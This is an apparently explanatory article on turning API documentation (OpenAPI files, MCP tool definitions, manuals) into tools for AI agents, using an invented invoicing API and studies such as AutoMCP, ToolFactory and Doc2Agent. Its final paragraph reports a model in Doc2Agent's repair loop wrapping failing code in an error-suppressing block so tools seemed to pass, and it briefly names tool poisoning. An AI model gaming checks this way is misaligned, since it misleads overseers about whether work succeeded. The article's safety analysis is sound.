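# Importing tools for AI agents from API documentation, and deriving safety constraints from it

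## How documentation becomes a tool

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step it outputs a request for an action, such as looking up an invoice, and receives the result. The actions it can request are its tools. Many tools rely on an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that an online service accepts from other programs. An importer is a program that turns the service's documentation into tools an agent can use straight away. This documentation may be a machine-readable specification, a manual, a PDF or a log of past requests. It also contains some of the limits an agent should respect, such as which inputs cannot be used together or who has to approve a payment.

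In the older approach, a programmer connects each service by hand. Marro and Torr (2026) point out in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that this is slow and expensive, because every new service or version requires updated client software, compatibility tests and coordination. They add that many connections are never built because they would cost more than they bring in. They expect agents to make connecting services nearly free, but warn that people who only monitor an automated connection are worse at stepping in when it fails.

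### An invoicing API as the example

Take an invented invoicing service. Its API has five operations, an operation being one method (GET, POST, DELETE) on one path:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `GET /invoices` | lists the invoices |
| `GET /invoices/{id}/remind` | emails the customer a payment reminder |
| `POST /invoices/{id}/refunds` | pays back all or part of an invoice |
| `DELETE /customers/{id}` | deletes a customer |
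| `POST /exports` | sends invoice data to an address given in the call |

The caller replaces `{id}` with a number. HTTP is the protocol programs use to make requests on the web, and by convention a GET request only reads data. The reminder operation breaks that convention, as operations in real APIs sometimes do.

Two rules appear only in prose. The refund operation's description requires callers to send only one of `amount_cents` and `full=true`, and the service rejects requests that contain both. A PDF guide to the API also requires a manager's approval for refunds above 500 euros, but the service does not check for it, so a request for 600 euros succeeds without approval.

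Four parties matter. The documentation supplier wrote or uploaded the documents. It is often the company behind the service, but it may be a stranger who posted a specification to a public collection. The operator, such as a wholesaler that bills its customers through the service, runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. The user, such as a clerk in the wholesaler's accounts department, gives the agent its task. The fourth party is the service itself, which accepts or rejects requests according to its own code, whatever the documents contain.

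### From the model's output to the service and back

The usual machine-readable format for documenting a web API is OpenAPI. Its purpose, in the OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0*, is to let people and programs find out what a service can do without its source code, and call it with "a minimal amount of implementation logic". The refund operation looks like this:

```yaml
paths:
  /invoices/{id}/refunds:
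    post:
      operationId: createRefund
      summary: Refund a paid invoice
      description: Send either amount_cents or full=true, never both.
      parameters:
        - name: id
          in: path
          required: true
          schema: { type: string }
      requestBody:
        required: true
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              type: object
              properties:
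                amount_cents: { type: integer }
                full: { type: boolean }
```

The file also contains settings that the operations share. A `servers` list gives the address, here billing.example/v1, and a `security` field names the accepted ways to log in.

Only some of this reaches the model. What the model receives is a tool definition: a name, a description and a schema of the inputs, which is a formal statement of what inputs exist, what type each has and which ones a call must include. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard by which a server offers such definitions to an agent's application. The project's release announcement of July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026), put downloads of its main development kits at close to half a billion a month (downloads, so this is no count of users). As an MCP tool, the refund operation becomes:

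```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "description": "Refund a paid invoice. Send either amount_cents or full=true, never both.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer" },
      "full": { "type": "boolean" }
    },
    "required": ["id"]
  }
}
```

In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition can also include an output schema and annotations, which are optional labels describing the tool's behaviour. Names should contain only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. A path with slashes and braces is therefore unsuitable as a name, so the importer has to create one, in this case from the `operationId`.

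The method, the path and the address have dropped out. The importer keeps them in a second record, which the model never receives:

```json
{
  "tool": "create_refund",
  "method": "POST",
  "server": "billing.example/v1",
  "path": "/invoices/{id}/refunds",
  "in_path": ["id"],
  "in_body": ["amount_cents", "full"],
  "credential": "billing_key"
}
```

Now suppose the clerk asks the agent to refund 125 euros on invoice 204. The host, which is the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls, sends the model this request together with the tool definitions. The model outputs a tool call, a few lines in JSON, the same plain-text format of named values as the records above:

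```json
{ "name": "create_refund",
  "arguments": { "id": "204", "amount_cents": 12500 } }
```

At this point no money has moved. The model has no connection to the service; its output is text, and something else has to act on it. OpenAI's developer guide, OpenAI's *Function calling*, describes the division of labour in the same way: the model passes data to the application, and the application's code takes the action. Under MCP, the host gives the call to a client, a component that talks to exactly one server, and the server turns the call into a web request:

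```http
POST /v1/invoices/204/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: billing.example
Authorization: Bearer (the stored key)
Content-Type: application/json

{"amount_cents": 12500}
```

The service issues the refund and returns a status code and some JSON, which may include a refund number. The server passes this back to the host as the tool's result. The host adds it to the conversation and sends everything to the model again, including the tool definitions and the original request. The model then either answers the clerk or makes another call.

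If the model puts both `amount_cents` and `full` in one call, the service rejects it, and the MCP server returns the error message as a tool result with the `isError` flag set to true. Model Context Protocol recommends that the host show such messages to the model, which can then correct the call and try again. Calling a tool that does not exist instead produces a protocol error, from which a model is less likely to recover.

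According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is also responsible for enforcing security policies and consent. It keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the context it needs. This is sensible for privacy, but it means that the server sending the refund tool's request cannot see why the clerk wanted the refund or whether a manager approved it in an earlier message.

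### One program for every tool

Operators who import tools often describe the result as new tools "without code changes". There is code, of course. But it is one general program, the executor, and it stays the same when a tool arrives. Stripped of error handling, it comes to a few lines:

```python
def execute(tool_name, args):
    r = records[tool_name]
    path = fill_in(r.path, args, r.in_path)
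    body = {k: args[k] for k in r.in_body if k in args}
    key = credentials[r.credential]
    return http_request(r.method, r.server + path, body, key)
```

This function looks up the tool's record, puts some inputs into the path and others into the body, attaches the key and sends the request. None of these steps is specific to invoices. To add `POST /exports`, the importer writes one more record and one more tool definition, and it can add a weather service the same way from that service's documentation. Each new tool is data that the function reads, so nobody has to write code unless an API needs something the executor's author did not foresee, such as an unusual way of signing requests.

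A hand-written wrapper is a separate function for each operation, with the path and inputs fixed in its code. A programmer writing `refund_invoice` might make it reject a call with both inputs before sending it, or stop at 500 euros and ask for a name. The general executor does neither unless somebody also supplies these rules as data.

Real wrappers seem to contain little judgement. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) traces the code of 116 official MCP servers, all from vendors that also publish a conventional web API. Of these servers, 88.6 percent ran wholly or partly on that API, and 92 percent of those implemented their tools as bare wrappers around it. One example compares GitHub's OpenAPI entry for searching repositories with the tool that GitHub's programmers wrote. The types and permitted values match, the input `q` is renamed to the more readable `query`,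 and the function passes the call straight to the API, all of which an executor could do from data.

The programmers also used judgement in deciding which operations to leave out. GitHub's API has over 600 operations, but its MCP server offers only 51 tools. Among the servers that Mastouri and colleagues could compare with a specification, the median share of operations offered was 19 percent. An importer that converts every operation makes no such selection, so for the invoicing API it would give the agent `DELETE /customers/{id}` simply because the file lists it.

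### History: three systems from 2023

The idea of a standard document from which a model learns to use any API goes back at least to *TaskMatrix.AI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a position paper from Microsoft. It proposed a platform where developers would register their APIs, each with a document containing a name, a list of parameters, a description, and optionally a usage example and "composition instructions" on how to combine the API with others. In the sample document, for a function that opens a file, the composition instructions are to open a file before reading or editing it and to close it afterwards. This is an early example of a constraint in API documentation written for a model.

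The sample also gives one parameter two names, `model` in the parameter list and `mode` in the explanation next to it. A person reads past this error, but a program that built its calls from the list would send an input that the function does not have.

In *Gorilla*, first published in May 2023, Patil, Zhang and colleagues worked with machine-learning models in public collections, which programmers load with a line of code. They converted the documentation of 1,645 such calls into JSON records. For each request, a search program found the best-matching record and added it to the prompt with the words "Use this API documentation for reference". The model could thus follow changes made to the documentation after its training. Because the search sometimes finds the wrong record, they included wrong records in the training so that the model would learn to disregard them. Still, adding documentation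 did not always help and sometimes made the results worse. The system mostly wrote calls without running them.

*RestGPT* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) presents a system designed to run API calls. It started from OpenAPI files, whereas earlier systems had mostly relied on small sets of purpose-built tools (Chameleon, for example, had 15). Because models of that time could take in only a limited amount of text, different modules read different parts of the file. A selector read the short descriptions of all operations and chose which to use. A caller read the full documentation for those operations and filled in the inputs, and an ordinary HTTP library sent the request. A parser then used the documented response format to write a small program that extracted the answer. Human evaluators judged that the system completed 75 percent of 100 tasks on a film database and 72.7 percent of 57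 tasks on the music service Spotify. Without the parser, these figures fell to 46 and 47.3 percent. The results reflect 2023 models, but later systems still separate choosing an operation, building the request and reading the response.

### Three uses of one document

API documentation can do three jobs for an agent, and an error does different harm in each.

Some of the documentation becomes text that guides the model. The model chooses a tool and fills in its inputs based on names and descriptions, so a wrong description can lead to a wrong choice. Suppose the summary of `GET /invoices/{id}/remind` reads "Get the reminder for an invoice", but the call actually sends the reminder. An agent that only needs to know whether a reminder exists may well call it, email a real customer, and receive a success code. Other errors of this kind do little harm, because the service rejects the call and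 the model reads the reason. Whoever writes the description can also place instructions in it for the model to follow, an attack known as tool poisoning.

The executor takes the method, path, server address and place of each input from the documentation and follows them exactly. A misspelt path produces a "not found" error and wastes a few minutes. A wrong address is worse, because the call may succeed. The example in the OpenAPI Initiative's specification lists a development, a staging and a production server for one API. If an importer picked the invoicing service's staging server, refunds would appear to succeed, but no customer would get any money. If the address belonged to somebody else, the executor would send them customer data and the login key. The model cannot catch either mistake, because the address is not in the tool definition.

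The documentation also contains constraints. The rule against combining `amount_cents` and `full` is a validity constraint, which a call must meet for the service to accept it. The requirement for a manager's approval is a safety constraint, because a call without approval is not allowed even though the service would accept it. If the importer only copies either rule into a description, the rule may serve only as guidance. OpenAI's strict mode, for instance, makes a model's arguments conform to the tool's schema. It would still let a call to the refund tool include both inputs, because the schema permits the combination and the rule against it appears only in the description.

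If the importer misses the validity constraint, the service returns an error message, but no such check catches a missing safety constraint. An importer that reads the OpenAPI file but not the PDF containing the 500-euro limit produces a tool that issues a 600-euro refund just as it issues one for 125 euros. Misreading the limit as 500 cents would be less harmful, because the tool would refuse nearly every refund and the clerk would complain within the hour. When the limit is missing, the error goes unreported because nobody complains about receiving a refund.

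## Converting an OpenAPI specification

An OpenAPI file is already structured data, so a program can turn it into tools without a language model. Mastouri and colleagues built an importer called AutoMCP to test how far this conversion gets. Another importer is part of FastMCP, an open-source project for building MCP servers, maintained by the company Prefect (Software Engineering Daily, *SED1920 FastMCP*, 2026). Two more are Docker's *OpenAPI Tool* and the importer in watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's platform for building agents. All four take roughly the same steps, but some of the small differences between them determine which mistakes an agent can make.

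### From the file to the request

The importer loads the file and resolves its references. Larger files often define a schema once and point to it from every operation that uses it:

```yaml
requestBody:
  content:
    application/json:
      schema:
        $ref: '#/components/schemas/RefundRequest'
```

The importer replaces the `$ref` line with the schema itself, because a tool definition has to make sense without the rest of the file. Some schemas contain themselves. For example, a customer record may list subsidiaries, which are also customer records, and a program that doesn't check for this would copy forever. Mastouri and colleagues cite a bug report about a circular reference that crashed FastMCP's generator.

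Next comes the choice of operations. By default, FastMCP and Docker's importer take all of them. In FastMCP the operator can narrow this down with an ordered list of rules, each of which matches operations by method, path or tag. For the wholesaler's accounts department the list might be:

```python
route_maps = [
    RouteMap(methods=["GET"], pattern=r"^/invoices$",
             mcp_type=MCPType.TOOL),
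    RouteMap(methods=["POST"], pattern=r"^/invoices/.*/refunds$",
             mcp_type=MCPType.TOOL),
    RouteMap(mcp_type=MCPType.EXCLUDE),
]
```

The first matching rule applies, so the last rule excludes everything else, including `DELETE /customers/{id}` and any operations the service adds later. FastMCP also accepts a function for more complicated choices, but the function runs after the rules and can restore an operation they excluded.

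Importers usually name each tool after its `operationId`, here `createRefund`. IBM requires an `operationId` for every operation, while Docker uses the method and path if it is missing. FastMCP uses the `operationId` only up to its first double underscore, cuts the name at 56 characters and appends a number if two names clash. Operations named `invoices__list` and `invoices__delete` would therefore both become tools called `invoices`, one with a number appended, and the model could tell listing from deleting only by their descriptions. The operator can avoid this by supplying names by hand.

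A web request carries its inputs in several places, namely the path, the query string, the headers and the body. An MCP tool has a single input schema, so the importer has to merge them, as Stainless' *From REST API to MCP Server* points out. Names can collide here too. If the refund's body had an `id` of its own, it would clash with the invoice's `id` in the path. Docker puts `body_` in front of every input from the body, and with that rule the refund operation becomes:

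```json
{
  "name": "createRefund",
  "description": "Refund a paid invoice. Send either amount_cents or full=true, never both.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "id": { "type": "string" },
      "body_amount_cents": { "type": "integer" },
      "body_full": { "type": "boolean" }
    },
    "required": ["id"]
  }
}
```

The description still contains the old name, `amount_cents`. A model will probably call the tool correctly anyway, but a program that later turns the either-or rule into a check needs a mapping from the old name to the new one. The schema also accepts a call with only an `id`, and the file doesn't specify whether the service would reject such a call or refund the whole invoice.

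Docker's importer also labels every GET, HEAD and OPTIONS operation as read-only. The label is correct for `GET /invoices`, but not for `GET /invoices/{id}/remind`, which emails a customer. A host that runs read-only tools automatically would send the reminders without asking anyone.

The server address and login method go into the executor's record. AutoMCP takes the first address in the `servers` list. In the OpenAPI Initiative's example, this is the development server, so calls might well succeed but use test data. IBM accepts only files that list exactly one address, without placeholders. FastMCP uses an address that the operator types in. This seems the safest of the three, because an address in a downloaded file may be outdated or hostile, and a paying customer of the invoicing service knows its address.

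The file names the login method but should not contain the key, so the operator stores the key where the executor can read it. AutoMCP writes a settings file with an empty slot for each secret, Docker has the operator define a header that uses a stored setting, and IBM attaches the tool to a saved "connection". The importer must also keep the key out of the input schema, although some files list it among the ordinary inputs. For example, the specification of OpenRouteService, a route-planning API, has a query input called `api_key`. If an importer copied every input, the model would have to find the key in the conversation or make one up.

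The executor's defaults can also cause mistakes. FastMCP drops query inputs with empty values, so if the model requests invoices with an empty customer filter, the service receives no filter and would probably return every customer's invoices. Docker's tools wait 30 seconds for a response by default. If the service takes 35 seconds to issue a refund, the executor reports an error even though the refund goes through, and a model that tries again may refund the customer twice.

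The last step is to shorten the response. IBM returns it whole by default. Docker cuts it off at 1 MB, which is still about 250,000 tokens (the units in which models read text) at four characters per token. A cut in the middle of a list is easy to miss, and an agent that adds up unpaid invoices from the first megabyte gets too low a total. Selecting fields is safer than cutting the response off at a fixed size. An importer can take the response format from the OpenAPI file, keep the refund number and the amount, and drop the rest, much as RestGPT's parser did in 2023.

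### Testing the conversion on 77 APIs

Mastouri and colleagues had reason to expect that plain conversion would do well, since most of the official servers in *From REST to MCP* are bare wrappers around the vendor's web API. Two of the 116 servers build their tools from each user's settings, so they have no fixed list to study. Of the other 114, 88.6 percent run wholly or partly on such an API. Only 3 of the 87 servers that run entirely on one have tools with controls such as rate limits or the cleaning of responses. A converted server therefore lacks little that a typical hand-written one has, but only because so few safeguards are written by hand.

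The team collected 80 specifications and tested 77, but does not explain the difference. AutoMCP turned all 8,890 operations in the 77 files into tools. In a sample of 2,190 calls, 1,666 (76 percent) succeeded, and 59 of the 77 APIs had no failures.

This number depends on how the study defined success. In the first version, *Making REST APIs Agent-Ready* (2025), which covered 50 APIs, the testers named the tool in the prompt and supplied valid inputs. A call succeeded if the service returned a success code and, for operations that write data, if reading the data back confirmed the change. These tests show whether the importer builds correct requests. They don't measure whether a model would choose the right tool for a clerk's request, so the success rate for whole tasks may be much lower.

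Failures clustered by API. In 15 of the 18 failing APIs, no sampled call worked, and three APIs (Stripe, GitHub and Clarifai) account for 305 of the 524 failures. If defects had affected operations independently, at a rate of one in four, hardly any large API would have passed every call, yet PagerDuty passed all 108 of its calls and Confluent all 107. The clustering follows from how OpenAPI files work. A file usually gives the server address and login method once for all operations, so a single mistake there breaks every call, while a wrong type for one input breaks only the operations that use that input.

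The team sorted the causes into five classes:

| Defect in the file | Example | What the operator sees | APIs | Failed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Login method missing or wrong | GitHub's file left out the login scheme | Every call comes back as unauthorised | 8 | 416 |
| B. Unusable server address | ADP's address was an unfilled template, `{{service-root}}` | No connection at all | 7 | 149 |
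| C. Required header or key prefix missing | Notion's service wants a `Notion-Version` header | The service rejects well-formed requests | 5 | 121 |
| D. Wrong input type | GitLab's project `id` was an integer in the file and a string in practice | A few operations fail and the rest work | 1 | 4 |
| E. Login missing on individual operations | Notion's file marked protected operations as public | Some calls come back as unauthorised while others work | 2 | 24 |

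Some APIs had several defects, so the columns add up to more than 18 APIs and 524 calls. An operator will notice most of these defects at the first call, so they do less harm than a misleading description or a missing approval rule, which this kind of test would not reveal.

### Repairing the file

Most of the repairs are small. ADP's file needed a proper address in place of the template. The file from Apaleo, a hotel-software company, had an outdated login procedure and no address for fetching access tokens. A seven-line patch made all its operations work. In the 2025 version of the study, people changed 174 lines in nine files by hand, including 102 lines for OpenRouteService, and the success rate over 1,023 calls rose from 76.5 to 99.9 percent.

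For the later version Mastouri and colleagues gave the job to a program, SpecFix. It uses a language model to compare the specification with the vendor's documentation and to propose changes for classes A, B and C. SpecFix found 19 of the 20 defects it was built to find and raised one false alarm. Of its 19 patches, 16 were correct. Successful calls went up to 2,063, or 94.2 percent, and the number of APIs without a failure from 59 to 67. (The recoveries listed API by API come to 388 calls where the total implies 397, so the true rate may be up to a point lower.)

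When the documentation did not contain the answer, the model made one up. Two of the three wrong patches used the placeholder `api.example.com` as the server address. The APIs that stayed broken for this reason appear to be Milvus and VictoriaMetrics, databases that customers can host themselves, in which case only the operator knows the address. The third wrong patch replaced a vendor's special identity header with a standard login. SpecFix also caused ten calls to fail across three APIs that had worked before, because it inferred from fragments of documentation that public operations needed a key.

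Clarifai, which makes image-recognition software, is an example of how one missed defect can leave every sampled call failing. Its file had defects of classes A, B and C. In 2025 a person changed 11 lines, and all 73 sampled calls then worked. SpecFix seems to have repaired two of the three defects and missed the third, and all 73 calls still failed.

None of this was dangerous in the test, since a placeholder address leads nowhere. A plausible but wrong address would be dangerous, because the executor would send the operator's key to it. SpecFix records its changes as a list of differences from the original file. Judging by the hand repairs, these lists are probably short. An operator can get most of the protection by spending a few minutes reading the changed addresses and login settings before using the file.

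### How many tools to show the model

AutoMCP generated 1,114 tools for GitHub, more than a model can use well. The first problem is the space their definitions take up. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a set-up in which 58 tools took about 55,000 tokens. At that rate, GitHub's tools would take roughly a million, and the host resends the definitions at every step.

As the number of tools grows, models become less accurate at choosing the right one well before the tool list fills their context. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) measured how often a model picked the right tool from ToolBench, a large test collection of public APIs. The model was right 92.4 percent of the time with 15 tools in view and 78.2 percent with 640. With 752 or more Alibaba Cloud tools, the list no longer fit into the model's context.

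The usual remedy is a search step that shortlists tools for each request, so the model chooses among, say, 15 candidates instead of thousands. With 3,616 tools, the best search method in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* led the model to the right tool in 81.6 percent of cases, against 72.1 and 70.6 percent for two older methods. Even 15 candidates may be too many. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1 percent of the time from lists whose length varied with the request, and 87.1 percent from lists fixed at five tools. The gap was widest when the right tool was on the list but not at the top (76.8 against 60.9 percent). On ToolBench, however, the variable lists contained the right tool slightly less often overall than the fixed lists did (61.9 against 64.7 percent).

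Agents have trouble with similar tools as well as with large numbers of tools. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that going from 100 to 500 tools, all small scientific functions, sometimes lowered accuracy, and attributed this to near-duplicates crowding out the right tool. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) identified similarity between options as the main cause of wrong choices among "skills", which are longer packages of instructions for an agent. API specifications contain many near-duplicates because they tend to have separate operations for listing, fetching and searching the same things.

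The safety risk of confusing two tools depends on which tools they are. An agent that lists invoices when it should have fetched one only wastes a call, but if it sends a reminder for an invoice instead of fetching it, it has written to a customer by mistake. Removing the reminder tool makes the second mistake impossible, however inaccurate the model is.

### Leaving operations out

Vendors already leave out most operations, and they tend to leave out a greater share of larger APIs. Among the 42 servers that Mastouri and colleagues could match with a specification, servers for APIs with up to 25 operations offered a median of 68 percent of the API's operations, while those for APIs with more than 300 offered only 6 percent. Vendors left out 93 percent of the operations that delete something and 81 percent of those that only read. The most frequently omitted areas were login management, permissions,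 settings and user accounts, with average omission rates between 89 and 95 percent. The researchers interpret this as deliberate curation. It may be, although some of these are also operations that few customers would ask an agent to use.

Of the 87 servers that run entirely on a web API, 64 offer all their tools and give operators no setting to turn any of them off.

AutoMCP can imitate the vendors' choices with a filter. For each category of operation, the team calculated the share that vendors omit, both as an average over APIs and over all operations pooled together. A category goes on the filter's list if either figure is in the top quarter among comparable categories. Six categories qualified: authorisation, authentication, settings, user management, deprecated operations and destructive operations. The filter removes an operation only if all of its labels are on this list.

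"Destructive" here refers only to the HTTP method DELETE. Applied to the invoicing API, the filter would keep the reminder, `POST /invoices/{id}/refunds`, which moves money, and `POST /exports`, which sends data to any address given in the call. It might also keep `DELETE /customers/{id}` if the vendor filed that operation under billing, a category that vendors often expose. The category for operations that change data without deleting it fell just short of the filter's threshold, with an average omission rate of 71.95 percent against a cut-off of 72.15. The filter is therefore a decent way to shorten a list, but it is not a safety measure.

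After filtering, AutoMCP merges pairs of operations such as `GET /invoices` and `GET /invoices/{id}` into one tool with an optional `id`. The tool fetches a single invoice if given an `id` and the whole list otherwise. Mastouri and colleagues tested 232 merged operations, and all of them behaved as before. Together, filtering and grouping cut the total from 8,890 tools to 6,768 and the median per API from 73 to 49. They removed 325 of GitHub's tools but left 789, more than ten times as many as GitHub's own server offers. The researchers say that getting closer to that server's number would require judgement about what users want to do.

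Merging operations into one tool makes it harder to restrict what an agent can do if some of those operations do more than read. Of the 99 merged tools on official servers, 6 combine several of the actions of creating, reading, changing and deleting. For example, one GitHub tool can read, change or delete a user's notification settings for a project. MCP's labels apply to a whole tool, so they can't mark one of its actions read-only and another destructive. A gate that checks only the tool's name must allow all three actions or block all three. To distinguish them, it would have to inspect the inputs of each call. AutoMCP avoids this problem by merging only GET operations, except where a GET does something other than read, like the reminder.

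A model can also call an operation that is missing from its list. If a search step shows it 15 tools out of 3,000, the rest remain in the executor, which may still carry out a call if the model names one of them, perhaps because it appeared in an earlier step. Only removing the operation's record prevents this. Even then, the login key keeps its full rights, so a second tool that can send arbitrary web requests with the same key could still delete a customer. Where the service offers keys with limited rights, the operator should use one whose rights match what the tools need.

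### Specifications written for developers

An OpenAPI file can be free of defects and still make poor tools. IBM warns that default OpenAPI specifications "often perform poorly as agent tools" and gives several reasons. Vendors write operations for developers, who can work out an operation's purpose from the operations around it and from other documentation, but an agent has only the tool definition. Operations also tend to have many inputs, while a tool should have a few that serve a single task. Finally, agents depend on rich descriptions, which many developers can do without.

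FastMCP's documentation goes further and advises against using its own importer to mirror an API to a model. It recommends conversion for getting started and prototyping, and claims that models do significantly better with servers designed for them by people. In *Your MCP Server is Bad and You Should Feel Bad*, FastMCP's creator Lowin (2025) likewise argues for designing servers around what the agent is supposed to accomplish. Neither FastMCP nor IBM backs its advice with measurements. Still, makers of importers have little to gain from discouraging their use, and the advice fits the findings on long lists of similar tools.

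It is less clear how much redesign is necessary. Mastouri and colleagues examined official servers, which are hand-made, and found that 90 percent of the tools they could match to a specification correspond to exactly one operation, as an importer's tools do. The servers' makers mostly chose which operations to offer. An operator can do the same in an afternoon with a list of rules and some rewritten descriptions.

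Rewriting the descriptions requires information that the OpenAPI file may not contain. For the invoicing API, the PDF guide has some of this information, including the rule about a manager's approval.

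## Converting manuals, PDFs and example interactions

A program can read an API's operations from the `paths` section of an OpenAPI file, but the PDF guide to the invoicing API has no such section. An importer that starts from a manual must find the operations in running text, work out which names are inputs, and decide how to handle facts the manual leaves out. A language model does most of this work. It may fill a gap with plausible but wrong details, whereas a plain converter typically copies the defects in its file.

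### Reference text and examples

Most API manuals mix two kinds of text. Reference text lists an operation's inputs with their types and meanings, while tutorials explain a task using sample requests. An importer needs both, because a sample request shows the exact address and the nesting of the inputs but usually leaves out the optional ones. It also has to keep them apart, because the values in a tutorial are only examples. If a refund tutorial contains `"amount_cents": 12500` and the importer treats that as the default, the resulting tool will refund 125 euros whenever the model omits the amount.

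*SpeCrawler* (Lazar, Vetzler et al., 2024) describes an IBM system that writes an OpenAPI file from a web page, processing the sample requests and responses separately from the reference text. A scraper collects the samples and pairs each request with its response, and a language model turns each pair into a bare specification. A model then reads the reference text and lists every input with its type, its place in the request, its description and whether it is required. The program deletes any input whose name does not appear on the page. When the program merges the results, the samples take priority for types and places, and the reference text takes priority for descriptions and required status.

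Checking that each input's name appears on the page takes almost no effort and catches invented inputs, but not invented descriptions of real ones. Lazar and colleagues noticed that models tend to write descriptions even where the page has none.

On 30 pages with about a hundred operations, 74 percent of the request inputs in the best version's files were correct, but the files contained only 46 percent of the inputs they should have had. The scraping seems to have been a bigger problem than the model. In a separate test with 15 examples, the researchers cut out the right piece of each page by hand, and the same model scored 0.94 out of 1 for finding input names. On ten difficult pages, GPT-4 Turbo received the whole pages and found 5 percent of the inputs, largely because six of the pages were too long for it. Newer models accept longer texts, so this failure should be rarer now.

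OASBuilder (Lazar and others, 2025) also writes OpenAPI files from web pages. According to Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues in *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs*, it adds missing descriptions and constraints such as formats and permitted values. Their own system fills gaps in existing specifications. If an operation has no description, a model writes one from the operation's name, method and inputs. With these additions, one large model did 2.9 percentage points better at choosing among 86 similar operations, but a small model did about 5 percent better without them.

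Such descriptions are a problem for safety because they contain no new information. Given `GET` and `remind`, a model would naturally write that the operation fetches a reminder. This reads like documentation, but it is a guess from the name, and in this case the guess is wrong.

### ToolFactory: a small model trained to extract

In *ToolFactory*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to convert documentation that follows no standard format. They downloaded 347 documents for public APIs that need no login and discarded those without usable API information, which left 167 documents with 744 operations. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, classified only 24 of these documents as fully organised. It also converted each document into JSON, and human experts checked the results, which then served as the correct answers.

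For each operation, the JSON format has one list for required inputs and one for optional inputs. It has no list for inputs that the document doesn't identify as either, so the extractor has to guess. The published example is the front page of a Pokémon card database. It contains a single sample request with a search input called `q`, and doesn't state that `q` is required. The correct answer still lists `q` as required, so the generated tool won't run without it. This matters little for a card database, but with the invoicing API, the same guess about `amount_cents` would produce a tool that can never send `full=true` without `amount_cents`.

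To do the extraction with a small open model, Llama-3-8B-instruct, the team used prompt tuning. They replaced the written instruction and format definition, about 572 tokens, with 20 artificial tokens. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and training adjusted the numbers for these 20 tokens until the model's output matched the correct answers. The model itself was not modified, so training changed only 81,920 numbers and took two hours on one graphics processor. The team calls the result APILlama.

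The test used 34 documents with 117 operations:

| Extractor | Valid JSON | Operations found | Input names: precision / recall | Input types correct | Tools that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with one example | 59% | 31 | 84% / 82% | 100% | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 with one example | 65% | 44 | 88% / 87% | 100% | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 with enforced format | 100% | 84 | 83% / 82% | 63% | 25 |
| APILlama | 97% | 66 | 92% / 92% | 100% | 26 |
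| Correct answers | | 117 | | | 50 |

Without an example in the prompt, Llama 3 produced no valid JSON, so the 20 tokens made a large difference. APILlama still missed 51 operations. Its scores for input names look better because they seem to cover only the operations it found.

The last row matters more for an operator. Even among tools built from the human-checked answers, only 50 of 117 worked. Many documents lack a usable example value, and some services had probably shut down, so perfect extraction would not have been enough. A tool counted as working if the service returned a success code and GPT-4o judged that the response was neither empty nor an error message, so even a tool that fetched the wrong customer's invoices would pass.

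The sample generated code has two faults that the test did not count. It turns off the server certificate check, so it would accept an impostor's server. It also retries any failed call without inputs, in case the service rejected unnecessary ones. If the service rejected a misspelt customer filter on `GET /invoices`, the tool would therefore repeat the request with no filter, as happens when FastMCP drops an empty one. Every tool comes from the same template, so an operator can find such faults by reading it once before importing anything.

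#### Finding values that work

Some failures came from example values that were wrong or missing. A document may require an "ID" without specifying which of several numbering systems to use. To fix this, Ni and colleagues collected inputs and outputs from tools that already worked. When a tool lacks a value, the program finds the five stored inputs with the most similar descriptions and the five with the most similar names, then tries their values on the live service. If one works, it becomes the documented example.

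The team tested this on 92 working tools for research on glycans (chains of sugar molecules), after hiding the example values and everything else from the same API. Using values from neighbouring databases, the method found a working value for 33 tools. GPT-4o, using its general knowledge and up to ten guesses per tool, found one for 17.

The method needs more care in a business. If an operator ran it over several companies' APIs, it might send one company's customer numbers to another. A borrowed value may also belong to a real customer. If the method tried that value on `DELETE /customers/{id}`, it would delete the customer and record the tool as successful.

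### Doc2Agent: repairing tools by using them

*Doc2Agent* (Ni, Jian and colleagues, 2025), the same group's next system, used larger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same 744 operations. It writes a Python function for each operation, calls the live service with the documentation's example inputs, and has a model check whether the response fits the description. If the function fails, a model rewrites it using the documentation, the code, the error message and, where values are missing, candidate values. This repeats for up to three rounds.

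This produced 443 working tools, or 59.5 percent. The researchers report that the repairs improved the pass rate by 47.6 percent. If that is a relative gain on these APIs, about 300 tools, or 40 percent, worked at the first attempt. This is close to the 43 percent that ToolFactory's human-checked answers achieved on its smaller test set. Most of the progress therefore seems to come from testing and repairing the tools, and less from reading the documentation better.

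Other figures from the same study need more caution. It claims working tools for 81.5 percent of the research APIs, but its results list 70 tools for 131 operations, which is 53 percent. It also reports a 55 percent higher success rate (45.3 versus 29.2 percent) than an agent that reads the raw documentation and writes its own requests, on tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The two averages come from different scoring methods, and the lower one includes forum tasks that Doc2Agent left out. The gains of 14 points on the simulated shop and 19 on its administration pages look too large for the scoring alone to explain, because when the researchers rescored another agent in the new way, its results on these two sites rose by only about 4 points.

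The generated tools have a clearer advantage in cost. A task cost 12 cents with them and $1.20 with raw documentation, which the agent had to read repeatedly.

During repairs, the model sometimes wrapped the failing code in a block that suppressed the error, so the tool seemed to pass. The researchers then put the test code where the model could not edit it. Any importer that repairs its own tools needs this separation, because a tool that hides its errors is worse than one that fails.

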